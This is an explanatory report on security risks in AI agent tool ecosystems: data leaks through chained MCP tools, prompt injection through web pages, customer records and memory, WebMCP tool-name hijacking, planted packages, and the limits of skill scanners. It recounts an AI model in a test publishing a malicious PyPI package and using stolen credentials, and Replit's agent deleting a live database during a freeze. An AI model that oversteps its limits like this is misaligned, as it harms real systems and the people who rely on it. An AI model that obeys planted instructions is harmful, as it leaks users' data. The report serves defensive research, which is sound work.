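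They then built ten chains with one tool for each ability, nine of them from randomly paired tools on different servers. They planted an instruction in content that each chain's first tool would read, and ran each chain ten times with automatic approval turned on. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked required the model to publish private work plans as the name of a music collection, an odd connection that the model didn't make.

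Zhao and colleagues also tested one chain of popular tools (a page fetcher, a file reader and an email sender) with several models and clients. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60.

### Three tools from three publishers

Suppose a small business installs three tools, each from a different honest publisher, and reviews each one before use.

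| Tool | What it does | What a separate review finds | Its part in a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch_page | Returns the text of a web page | No access to files or email | Brings in a stranger's instruction |
| read_file | Opens files in the accounts folder | No network access | Supplies the private data |
| send_email | Sends a message that the agent writes | No access to files | Carries the data out |

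The owner asks the agent to check a supplier's page for delivery dates. A stranger has left a comment there asking AI assistants to email the latest bank statement to an address for verification. If the model follows this instruction, the agent calls read_file and then send_email. Every tool works as described, and all three reviews were correct.

Reviewing each tool separately misses the leak because the risk depends on which tools the agent has together. When the business had only the first two, the agent had no obvious way to send the statement out. The email tool passed its own review but gave the agent a way to do so, so the business should have checked the whole set of tools again when it installed that one.

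A registry can't do this check, because it doesn't know what else a user has installed. Zhao and colleagues' counts give about 37.6 million ways to pick one tool for each ability (487 × 406 × 190), and most of these combinations will never occur on any user's machine. A client only has to check the tools that are installed. It can label each one with its abilities and warn the user when the labels together cover all three. A language model could do much of the labelling. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one found 98% of the abilities that human reviewers confirmed, though about one in seven of its labels was wrong. A dishonest publisher could still hide an ability by leaving it out of the description.

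Labels must also account for less obvious ways to send data. A tool that only fetches pages can leak information by including it in the address it requests, so an agent with only read_file and fetch_page could leak a file's contents. Help Net Security describes a case called ForcedLeak, in which Salesforce's agent read a malicious record submitted through a web form, looked up sensitive records and leaked them through the address of an image.

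### How common the combination is

The vendor Noma Security found a much higher rate of dangerous combinations of abilities than Zhao and colleagues did. Noma analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. According to Help Net Security's report on Noma's whitepaper, half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data. Zhao and colleagues found only two servers with all three abilities among the 96 that could send data out.

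Noma concentrated on popular servers, while Zhao and colleagues collected widely from public listings, but definitions may matter more than this difference in samples. Zhao and colleagues counted only abilities that worked when they tried them, which cut the number of risky tools by about four fifths. If Noma counted what tools appear able to do, its figure would be higher. Noma also sells security products, so it has an interest in a high figure.

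Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) reports that, in the same Noma analysis, 76% of the MCP servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities and 60% could change data or the state of a system. The 60% figure includes many tools, such as calendars, that people install to make such changes.

Noma lists four other dangerous patterns. One combines untrusted input with the ability to run code. In DockerDash, an attacker hid an instruction in a published software image, and Docker's AI assistant ran the attacker's commands when it inspected the image. Another pattern can cause harm without an attacker, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executive records during a freeze on changes. Checking for the three abilities behind a data leak would not necessarily have caught either case.

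### Giving each tool its own context

If these attacks depend on a shared context, a client could stop them by running a separate model session for each server, containing only that server's tool descriptions. The session that makes payments would then not contain the quotation tool's description, and the attempt to add a hidden fee would fail. This is a good solution for tools that people don't need to use together, because they lose very little by separating them.

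Keeping tool descriptions separate has more drawbacks when a task needs several tools. To email a summary of a web page, the agent must pass text from one tool to another, and that text may contain a stranger's instruction. Separating the descriptions doesn't prevent this. The client could pass on only simple values, such as dates and amounts, which would block most instructions but also rule out the summary. Some component also has to compare the descriptions to decide which server gets a request, so a publisher can still try to influence that choice.

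Honest descriptions also refer to other tools. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a filter for suspicious wording on 125 honest descriptions, and it wrongly flagged nine. Six of the nine only named a related tool on the same server, for example to indicate which file reader the model should use. Separating servers from one another would preserve such advice, but it would be lost if every tool were separated.

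A less drastic approach keeps the shared context but restricts the order of calls. *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem*, a vendor's paper, recommends blocking sequences that go from untrusted content to sensitive data to a public destination. This would stop the leak of the bank statement. But an agent that checks a supplier's page, opens an invoice and emails it to the supplier follows much the same sequence, so the client would have to block useful work or ask the user for approval. Many users have turned off such requests. Zhao and colleagues cite figures showing that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced ones let their agents act without approval.

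Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shaikh and Montaruli measured how much useful work an agent would lose under isolation. The framework tests show why this matters. The framework AG2 had the lowest attack success rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. It may also fail to complete a user's own outgoing calls, but Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test ordinary tasks.

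Pydantic AI came second, at 16.6%, because it stops with an error if two tools have the same name. This blocked every attack in which the hostile server reused a legitimate tool's name, but the error occurred before the framework called the model, so the user's task didn't run either.

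## Web pages, tool results and project files that steer the choice of tool

Besides comparing tool descriptions, an agent may install a package because a setup guide names it, start a server because a project folder lists it, or call a tool because a note in its memory recommends it. An attacker who can write to the guide, the folder or the memory can change which tool the agent uses, sometimes without publishing a tool.

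Text can steer an agent's choice of tool without containing a harmful instruction. If a stranger's comment tells an agent to email a bank statement, a careful model may refuse because the act is harmful. But setup guides normally tell developers to install packages, and such an instruction does damage only if the package is malicious.

| Setting | What the agent reads | Who can write it | What the user usually sees |
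|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Setup guides and documentation | Maintainers, and anyone whose edits they accept | One install command among many |
| Coding | Project settings for the assistant | The same people, and malware on a developer's machine | At most a request to trust the folder |
| Browsing | Tools that a web page offers | The site's owner, its suppliers and any script on the page | The page, and perhaps a list of tool calls |
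| Company systems | Customer records and tickets | Often anyone who can fill in a form | An ordinary record |
| Company systems | Catalogues of internal services | Other teams in the company | The finished answer |
| Any | The agent's memory | Anyone whose words the agent stores | Nothing until a later tool call |

### A package that didn't exist

A coding agent that sets up a project runs the install commands in the project's instructions. If one of those commands names a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name, just as they can register package names that models invent.

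Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which a document named a missing package. The model Claude Mythos 5 was taking a security test that required it to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

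Claude found the fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included a Python package to install from PyPI, but no such package existed. Claude reasoned that if it published one under that name, the company's systems would install it automatically. It opened an email account, used it to register with PyPI, and uploaded a malicious package.

The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

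The 15 systems can't have been following the setup instructions, which existed only inside the test. At least some were automated scanners, so the count doesn't measure how many developers or agents would install a missing package that a document recommends. But the case shows that a stranger can claim a missing package's name and have code running on other people's machines within an hour.

Anthropic first described the incident as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,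 compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

An agent that finds a missing package name could therefore be the attacker instead of the victim. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. For most users, the greater danger is that their agent installs a package somebody else planted.

### Packages installed without review

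On February 28, 2026, the developers of a cryptocurrency trading agent accepted a code change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The change added the package @solana-launchpad/sdk. SecurityV0 (2026) calls this package bait because it contained no malicious code but automatically installed a second package that stole settings files and cryptocurrency wallet credentials.

A reviewer who read only the package named in the change would have found nothing wrong. The security firm ReversingLabs linked the bait to a North Korean group that had published more than 60 malicious packages over about seven months. SecurityV0 doesn't explain whether Claude or a person chose the package, or what the agent had read about it beforehand. The case is good evidence that a planted package can get into a project through an agent's work, but it offers little evidence about what leads an agent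 to pick one.

Agents install so many packages that a person would struggle to check each one. Bloom Security estimates, based on data from dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer or similar device on a company's network, and close to 350 on a developer's machine (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). These figures exclude the additional packages that each one brings in.

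On a developer's machine, that is about 17 packages per working day. Usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer before the agent installs it. Some of the 350 may be repeat installs, which carry less risk than a new choice, but Bloom's estimate doesn't separate the two.

Even a very low rate of malicious packages would matter at this pace. Suppose that one in every 10,000 packages an agent installs is malicious. A developer's machine with 350 installations a month has 4,200 in a year, so the chance of at least one malicious package is

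1 − 0.9999⁴²⁰⁰ ≈ 34%.

The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the formula treats every installation as a separate risk. If most installations repeat earlier choices, the true chance is much lower.

### Project files that declare tools

A project folder can also contain settings for a coding assistant. These may list MCP servers and the command that starts each one, or commands that the assistant should run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. This helps teams, because everyone who copies the project gets the same tools. But whoever edits the settings file chooses those tools, and the model doesn't compare them with alternatives.

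Two worms (self-spreading malicious programs) exploited such files in 2026. According to SC Media, Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 software packages in May. OpenAI confirmed that the attack reached two employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material. In June, Miasma put backdoors in 32 of Red Hat's packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

Both worms spread through the systems that developers use to build and publish software. They also used the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor so they could run again after the first infection. An infected package normally runs when someone installs or uses it. A command in an assistant's settings can run each time a developer opens the project, and deleting the infected package doesn't necessarily remove that command.

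If the developer then shares the changed settings with colleagues on the project, they may get them too. SC Media doesn't report how many machines the worms reached this way or which settings they changed, so it is unclear how much of the damage came through the configuration files.

A person can spot a change to these files more easily than a bad choice by the model, because the files are short and seldom need editing. A team could require a second person to approve every change to them. That wouldn't protect a developer who opens a stranger's project, where the settings may have been malicious from the start. In that case the client has to get the user's approval before it starts anything the project declares, and it should show the full command.

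### Web pages that offer tools

Browser agents have mostly worked by looking at a page and imitating a person's clicks and typing. WebMCP is a draft standard that lets a page offer tools to the agent directly. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* describes the process. The page first registers each tool with the browser, giving it a name, a description and a list of parameters. The agent gets the current list from the browser and picks a tool. The browser then runs the page's code for that tool with the same access as the user's signed-in session.

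Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle from an online shop. The shop's page offers one tool that searches the catalogue and another that adds an item to the cart. The agent can call these tools without having to find the right buttons, and the user sees the kettle appear in the cart. When the agent leaves the shop, it should lose access to both tools.

WebMCP is in live use but still experimental. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that in August 2026 Shopify added ten tools to every shop built on its standard template system. That month, OpenAI also let ChatGPT's desktop browser use tools from web pages. Chrome and Edge are running trials. None of the companies has published figures on how often agents call these tools.

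The site's owner may not have written the tools. Shopify wrote the ones on its customers' shops, and Cloudflare's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* describes a service that adds tools to a page on its way to the visitor, without changing the site's code. Most pages also load scripts from other companies for advertising or counting visitors. Browsers treat these scripts as part of the site, so they can register tools too.

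Users can't discover the tools by looking at the page, and OpenAI warns that site tools may offer functions the page doesn't otherwise have. ChatGPT does show each tool call in the conversation and lists the tools it has used under the name of the website. A tool from an advertising script would presumably appear under the shop's name, and the user couldn't tell from that name who wrote it.

### Scripts that change the tools on a page

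Lee and colleagues tested what an attacker who controls one such script could do. They gave agents four tasks: finding and saving an article, sending a sales report, buying goods online, and updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the task's data reached the attacker. The last column of the table gives the share of runs, averaged over the three models, in which the agent still completed the user's task.

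| What the script does | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers the real tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Removes the real tool and takes its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Adds a tool whose description orders the agent to call it | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Puts such an order in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
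| Adds a tool with a plausible business name | 55% | 50% | 12% | 83% |
| Adds a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

Taking over the real tool's name worked nearly every time, because the agent was shown only one tool with that name and had nothing to compare it with. A better model can't do much about this. Both versions of this attack succeeded every time against the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and almost as often against the newer models. However, the fake tools in these tests usually stopped the task at its first step, so a user would probably have noticed the problem.

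Adding a new tool worked less often but was harder to notice, since the agent usually still finished the job. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether real users would spot the extra call.

The tool with a business name is the clearest case of steering without a command. The description of one example, report_formatter, contained no order to the agent, only a warning that unformatted reports might display incorrectly. The researchers credit the name alone for the attack's 39% average success rate, but the warning may have helped.

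The attack's success also depends on when the script acts. A tool description containing an instruction succeeded in 82% of runs if the tool appeared before the agent had handled any sensitive data, but in only 28% if it appeared just before the final step. Replacing a real tool always worked before the agent started, but never after the agent had read the list of tools. That result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the script replaced the tool during the task and succeeded 94% of the time on average.

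The study's results for false labels are also hard to interpret. When the malicious tool was marked as read-only, the attack succeeded in 87% of runs in one test but only 6% in another. In the first test, the malicious tool was called audit_logger and the harmless-looking tool used for comparison had a different name, so the name may explain much of the higher success rate. Every result in that test is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that there were as few as five runs per model.

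All the experiments used a software library that imitates WebMCP, not the version built into Chrome, so the attacks might work differently in an ordinary browser.

### Who owns a tool on a shared page

Lee and colleagues tried two defences, and no data reached the attacker with either. The first, against stolen names, recorded each tool's origin (the web address its code belonged to) and refused a second tool with the same name from a different origin. The second, against added tools, limited the data that a tool from another origin could receive. The agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts under the second defence, which therefore prevented the harm without improving the agent's choice.

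Both defences depend on knowing which company a tool came from, and a browser often can't identify it. For example, a script from an advertising company that runs inside a shop's page has the shop's origin. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *WebMCP-Phalanx* and instead have the browser give each script a secret credential when it registers a tool. Only a script with that credential can replace or remove the tool. This cut the success of both kinds of tampering from 20 out of 20 attempts to none.

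The credential proves that the same script still controls a tool, but not that the script is safe. A malicious script can get a credential for its own tools like any other script, and it may still claim a name before the real tool does. The researchers want browsers to record which script registered each tool, and sites to declare which scripts they trust. They have not tested either measure.

Current products have partial protections. According to *WebMCP Site Tools* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex ignores tools from frames (separate pages embedded in the main one). This blocks tools from an advertisement in its own frame, but not tools from a script that the main page loads directly. Codex also treats tool definitions as untrusted and requires consequential actions, such as purchases, to pass a safety review, which may ask the user to confirm.

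Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to keep each tool description under 500 characters. A client that enforced this limit would reject the very long description in Lee and colleagues' study, but not report_formatter, whose short name and warning would easily fit.

### Company connectors, records and catalogues

A connector lets an agent use one of a company's systems, such as its email or customer database. Employees often can't add connectors on their own. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains that in ChatGPT's business workspaces, only an owner or administrator can add a custom MCP connection, and each employee must then link an account before using it. Restricting who can add connectors is much safer than letting agents search a public registry. But the approved tools can be powerful, and the agent still chooses among them based partly on what it reads in the company's records.

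Outsiders write many of the records that agents process. The ForcedLeak attack, in which Salesforce's agent leaked sensitive records through an image URL, began with a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce stored the attacker's entry as a lead (a record of a possible customer). Help Net Security reports that when an employee later asked the agent to process the lead, the agent treated the text in it as authoritative.

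The agent could already search the records and load images, so the attacker didn't need to add a tool. The text in the lead changed which of these functions the agent used for a routine request. The employee saw an ordinary sales enquiry. The security check allowed the image because its domain was still on Salesforce's list of approved sites.

Large companies may also keep a catalogue of their APIs, the interfaces that let one program use another. An agent that searches the catalogue for a billing service chooses by description, as it would in a public registry, but the publishers are other teams in the company. One team might call its service the official one, or leave an old entry in place after replacing the service. Either could send agents to the wrong service without anyone intending harm.

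The experiments on persuasive descriptions don't show how often such attacks happen inside companies, but the attacks don't require a public catalogue. An attacker who takes over one employee's account might be able to edit an entry that many agents read. A company can at least give each entry a named owner and decide which service is official, which is much harder in an open registry.

### Preferences stored in memory

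A tool's output can keep influencing an agent after the tool is removed. In one test in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, a tool on one page returned instructions about a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the tool's output was still in the conversation.

Memory can extend this effect to new conversations. Many agents save facts and preferences from earlier sessions, such as a user's request for vegetarian restaurants, and add the relevant ones to the model's context when a new task begins. An attacker could try to store a preference for a particular tool.

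*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly such an entry affects later choices. The study took 36 tools from each of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two collections that developers use to build agents, and gave the agent a safe and a risky version of each. The agent's instructions favoured the safe version, and the risky version's label described it as harmful.

The researchers then had the agent save an instruction to use the risky version. They cleared the conversation, leaving only the memory, and gave the agent an ordinary task. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials. With an empty memory or a harmless entry, they never chose it.

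A stored entry could also change the order of an agent's steps, for example by making a payment before the check that should come first. This worked in 53% to 69% of trials. The agent still preferred a risky tool after more than 30 rounds of conversation. Telling it that it had made a mistake helped only briefly, because the entry stayed in memory and the agent returned to the risky tool on later tasks.

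The researchers had told the agents to put stored preferences ahead of their default guidelines, which makes the result less surprising. But removing that instruction lowered the success rate only to 94% on GPT-5 mini and Claude, and left it at 100% on Gemini. Adding 100 harmless entries to the memory had a similarly small effect.

Getting the entry stored is the harder step for an attacker. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can talk to the agent but can't edit its memory directly. This could happen if several people share an agent, but a stranger usually can't talk to somebody else's personal assistant. When the agent summarised conversations before saving them, the malicious preference survived in only 61% to 64% of trials, but the agent followed it whenever it survived.

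Xu and colleagues also tested a defence that stores the developer's rules separately from users' preferences and tells the model that the rules take priority. The table shows how often the agent still chose the risky tool.

| Collection | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

The defence worked well for GPT-5 mini but made no difference to Gemini on LlamaIndex. Claude's failure rate was about 20 times as high on one collection as on the other, so a developer can't assume that a good result in one set-up will hold in another. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may follow the order of priority better.

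When a client knows that a tool is unsafe, it can more simply leave the tool off the agent's list, and then no stored preference can make the agent choose it. This doesn't help when both tools are acceptable in general but only one suits the task, or when nobody has yet discovered that the preferred tool is malicious.

### What a filter for hidden commands would catch

A filter that looks for commands would help against some of these attacks, and is most likely to work when the text explicitly tells the agent to do something unrelated to the user's request. In ContextCrush, for example, poisoned coding documentation contained hidden instructions to read a developer's files and post them publicly, according to Help Net Security.

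| Case | What the filter would find | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak and ContextCrush | Instructions to collect and send private data | Caught |
| Web tool whose description orders a call | An instruction to the agent | Caught, unless the attacker rewrites it |
| Stored preference for a tool | An instruction that the user might really have given | Caught only at the cost of false alarms |
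| Setup guide that names a malicious package | A normal install command | Missed |
| Project settings that start a malicious server | A normal setting | Missed |
| Web tool that takes a real tool's name | Possibly a copy of the honest description | Missed |
| Web tool with a plausible business name | No command | Missed |

*WebMCP-Phalanx* filtered the page's tool descriptions and results through a second language model that couldn't call any tools. Without a defence, 69 of 80 attacks through tool descriptions succeeded, and with the filter none did. The filter cut successful attacks through tool results from 42 of 80 to 2. The agent still completed about as many tasks as it did without an attack.

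The filter did much worse against an attacker who knew its instructions and could see which attempts worked. That attacker got 15 of 16 malicious descriptions past it, typically after one rewrite, by moving the persuasive wording into the tool's name. Lee and colleagues had already found that names could influence an agent's choice. When they deleted suspicious descriptions, the attack never worked with an irrelevant name, but it worked 70% of the time with a name that sounded like an essential step in the task.

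One proposed defense is to stop the agent from calling any tool until a filter has checked every tool's metadata, including its name. But the filter would still have to judge a name like report_formatter, which could just as easily belong to a legitimate tool.

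## What scanners find in public tool listings and what they miss

The filter in *WebMCP-Phalanx* checked a tool's text just before the agent used it. Registries and security companies also scan tools before anyone installs them, and publish counts of the bad ones. The reported share of bad skills ranges from a fraction of one percent to more than a third. Most of this variation comes from what each scanner can inspect and what its makers count as bad.

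### Three ways to check a tool

A scanner can read a tool's text, analyse its code or run it in a test environment.

| Check | What it misses | What it can examine in a remote tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Whether the publisher is telling the truth | The metadata |
| Analysing the code | Code that the tool downloads later, and the reason for a risky function | Nothing, or a public copy that may be out of date or false |
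| Running the tool | Anything the tool doesn't do during the test | The results of trial calls, but not what the publisher does with the data |

When scanning skills, the instruction text matters more than the code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of the harmful elements in the instruction files and only 8.5% in code. Most skills on ClawHub have no code to analyse, since *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found code files in only about 10% of them.

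A language model can read instructions that a search for fixed phrases would miss. VirusTotal (2026) uses the fast model Gemini 3 Flash to read a skill's instructions and scripts together and summarise what the skill does, regardless of what it claims to do. But Noma Security points out in Help Net Security that a skill's effects depend on the conversation in which the agent loads it, so no summary can list them all in advance.

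A remote tool's public code repository is weak evidence of what its server runs. In *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article Ox Security contributed to The Hacker News, the company's research lead notes that a remote server can run completely different code from its repository.

### From 4,287 suspects to 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues used all three checks on 98,380 skills collected from two registries in January 2026. A scan of the text and code flagged 4,287. The team then ran each of these in a sealed environment for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords as bait, and 762 showed at least one sign of trouble. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

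| Stage | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Flagged by the scan of text and code | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

A company that stopped after the first scan could have announced that 4.4% of skills were malicious, about 27 times the confirmed rate. The scan's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was

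157 / 4,287 ≈ 3.7%.

If all the flagged skills that weren't confirmed as malicious were harmless, the scan wrongly flagged 4,130 of 98,223 harmless skills, or 4.2%. Harmless skills outnumbered confirmed malicious ones by more than 600 to 1, so even this small error rate produced far more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose someone tests the same scan on 157 malicious skills and 157 benign ones. It would flag all 157 malicious skills and about seven benign ones, for a precision of 157/164, or about 96%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that result, although nearly all of the scan's flags in a real registry would be wrong.

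A scanner needs a very low false-alarm rate to work well in a registry. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and a manual review confirmed 400 of them. The 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of the skills scanned, low enough that about two thirds of the flags were correct.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects by hand and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to take effect. At that rate, the test runs missed about 80 attacks in the full set. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off within 60 seconds. These skills may be harmless, since legitimate software also contains code that runs only under certain conditions, but a one-minute test can't show whether they are.

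### Suspicious, vulnerable and malicious

Koc and colleagues studied 67,453 ClawHub skills that were public on May 31, 2026. ClawHub's automated review classed 25,504 of them (37.8%) as suspicious and 206 (0.3%) as malicious. One of the scanners behind these verdicts, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, warns about what a skill would be able to do if something went wrong, so it could warn about a skill that manages a company's servers even if the publisher is honest.

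Ordinary features can also look like theft. The library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) contains skills that read the user's key for a service and then contact that service. Some scanning rules treat this combination as an attempt to steal the key. Scanners also flag security tools, because these tools have to describe the attacks they look for. A list of heavily flagged skills on ramimac.me includes a malware scanner with 126 findings against it.

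Snyk, which sells security scanning, gives the example of a skill that asks to run commands on the user's machine. The request is reasonable for a tool that installs software but alarming for a recipe finder, and a scanner that matches fixed patterns has to flag both or neither. Snyk also tested SkillGuard, a free skill that claimed to scan other skills for malware, and found that it was malware itself.

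A vulnerable tool has a flaw that someone else could exploit, and its publisher may have meant no harm. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports critical security issues in 534 skills, or 13.4% of its sample. Snyk confirmed by hand that at least eight malicious skills were still available on ClawHub at the time of publication. That count excludes skills ClawHub had already removed, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 534 were malicious.

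Automated reviewers can also report flaws that don't exist. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent built on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and a second agent using the same model kept just over 15,000 of them. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted only 438, or 19%. Haiku may have rejected some real flaws, but the count of 15,000 is unreliable when a different model rejects about four fifths of a random sample.

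### What the "Plug and Pray" percentages measure

Ox Security's "Plug and Pray" report of November 2026 covers 542,207 software components that the company analysed between July and October. These include ordinary packages from npm and PyPI as well as MCP servers and skills, so the total is a poor guide to how many agent tools Ox examined.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged and 26% of the skills it flagged. It found code that runs during installation or loading in 16% of the flagged servers and 0% of the flagged skills. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills, so it must count at least some of these instructions separately from prompt injection and tool poisoning.

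The 22% is a share of the flagged servers, and the magazine doesn't report how many servers Ox checked or flagged. If Ox flagged one in 100 of the servers it checked, 0.22% of all those checked had prompt injection or tool poisoning, and if it flagged one in ten, 2.2% did. Either figure is compatible with Kraishan's census of the official registry, which found no openly worded tool poisoning.

Ox's other findings show why these servers are hard to check. Outsiders can't verify the code of the 67% that run on infrastructure the publisher controls. A scanner that looks for suspicious changes would have had no clean version to compare with the 82% that were malicious from the first observed version. Ox could identify who owned the source for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

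Ox sells software security products, and its article in The Hacker News advertises a report and a webinar. The article is clearer about its denominator, which is 5,095 different host names taken from 15,465 server listings in five registries. About 2.3% of the host names no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server.

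### Counts without a common denominator

VirusTotal and the security company Acronis have also published large numbers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gives 35,878 as the number of submitted skills it analysed, not the number it found to be malicious. The sample is also unusual, because people often submit files they already suspect, while ClawHub has VirusTotal scan its skills routinely.

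Acronis, which sells security software, counted more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reports that they posed as utilities and installed trojans, password stealers and cryptocurrency miners. The article doesn't give the number of skills Acronis checked or the period it covered.

Acronis's count of 575 may include skills that ClawHub had already deleted, so dividing it by the 67,453 skills on ClawHub in May would be misleading. ClawHub's 206 malicious skills, by contrast, were all still public on a single day. Adding Acronis's count to Koi Security's 341 could count many skills twice, because the two companies may have found the same ones.

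| Source | Skills checked | What the source counted | Result | Share of skills checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | "Suspicious" in ClawHub's automated review | 25,504 | 37.8% |
| Snyk | About 4,000 | Critical security issues | 534 | 13.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Flagged by a scan of text and code | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | "Malicious" in ClawHub's automated review | 206 | 0.31% |
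| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by a test run and by hand | 157 | 0.16% |
| Acronis, in Help Net Security | Not reported | Malicious | More than 575 | Unknown |

The studies mostly agree when we compare only the skills they call malicious. Their three rates range from 0.16% to 0.31%. The studies used different methods and collected data in different months, though they probably share some skills. All three rates may be too low because detectors miss attacks.

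Koi's early audit of ClawHub is the exception, at about 12%. The registry was still small, and a single campaign can add hundreds of listings. Such campaigns also make the number of malicious skills a poor guide to the number of attackers. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their confirmed skills to one attacker who imitated known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and also found that a few large campaigns dominated the sample.

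These rates are for skills only. Neither Kraishan nor Ox provides a rate of malicious MCP servers. Kraishan's corrected figure of about 7.6% counts servers with high-severity problems caused by careless code, and Ox's percentages have no usable denominator.

### Scanners rarely agree

Different scanners mostly flag different skills. In *Context Matters* (2026), at least one of five scanners flagged 19.29% of skills, but all five agreed on only 33. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of the flagged skills on ClawHub had been flagged by just one of three scanners.

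The scanners' results differ largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub's review classed as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of those but 75.3% of the skills classed as suspicious. The review uses the scanners' results to reach its verdict, so these percentages can't show which scanner is more accurate. Koc and several co-authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, which gives them an interest in the conclusion that registries need several scanners.

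*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports an independent check in which two people with security experience judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers flagged any skill that raised a concern a human should review, which is a lower bar than calling it malicious.

| Scanner | Share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with | Share of the reviewers' concerns that it caught |
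|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis of text and code | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

The reviewers still saw a reason for concern in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages describe a pool of 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

A scanner's results also depend heavily on the test. Cisco's skill scanner caught 91% of the 80 malicious skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) but also flagged 55% of the 60 honest ones. In *MalSkillBench*, Cisco's static scanner caught only 36% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 10% of the honest ones. The malicious skills differed, and the two studies may have set different thresholds for counting a skill as flagged.

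Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always help. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, adding one to Cisco's scanner lowered the share of malicious skills it caught to 85% and raised the share of benign skills it flagged to 67%.

### Malicious skills that passed

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026) describes a test of Cisco's scanner and those used by ClawHub and skills.sh. The company wrote four openly malicious skills. One got past ClawHub's checks on the first attempt, and others got past Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, which come from Gen, Socket and Snyk. Three of the skills took less than an hour in total to plan and write, and the fourth took a few hours.

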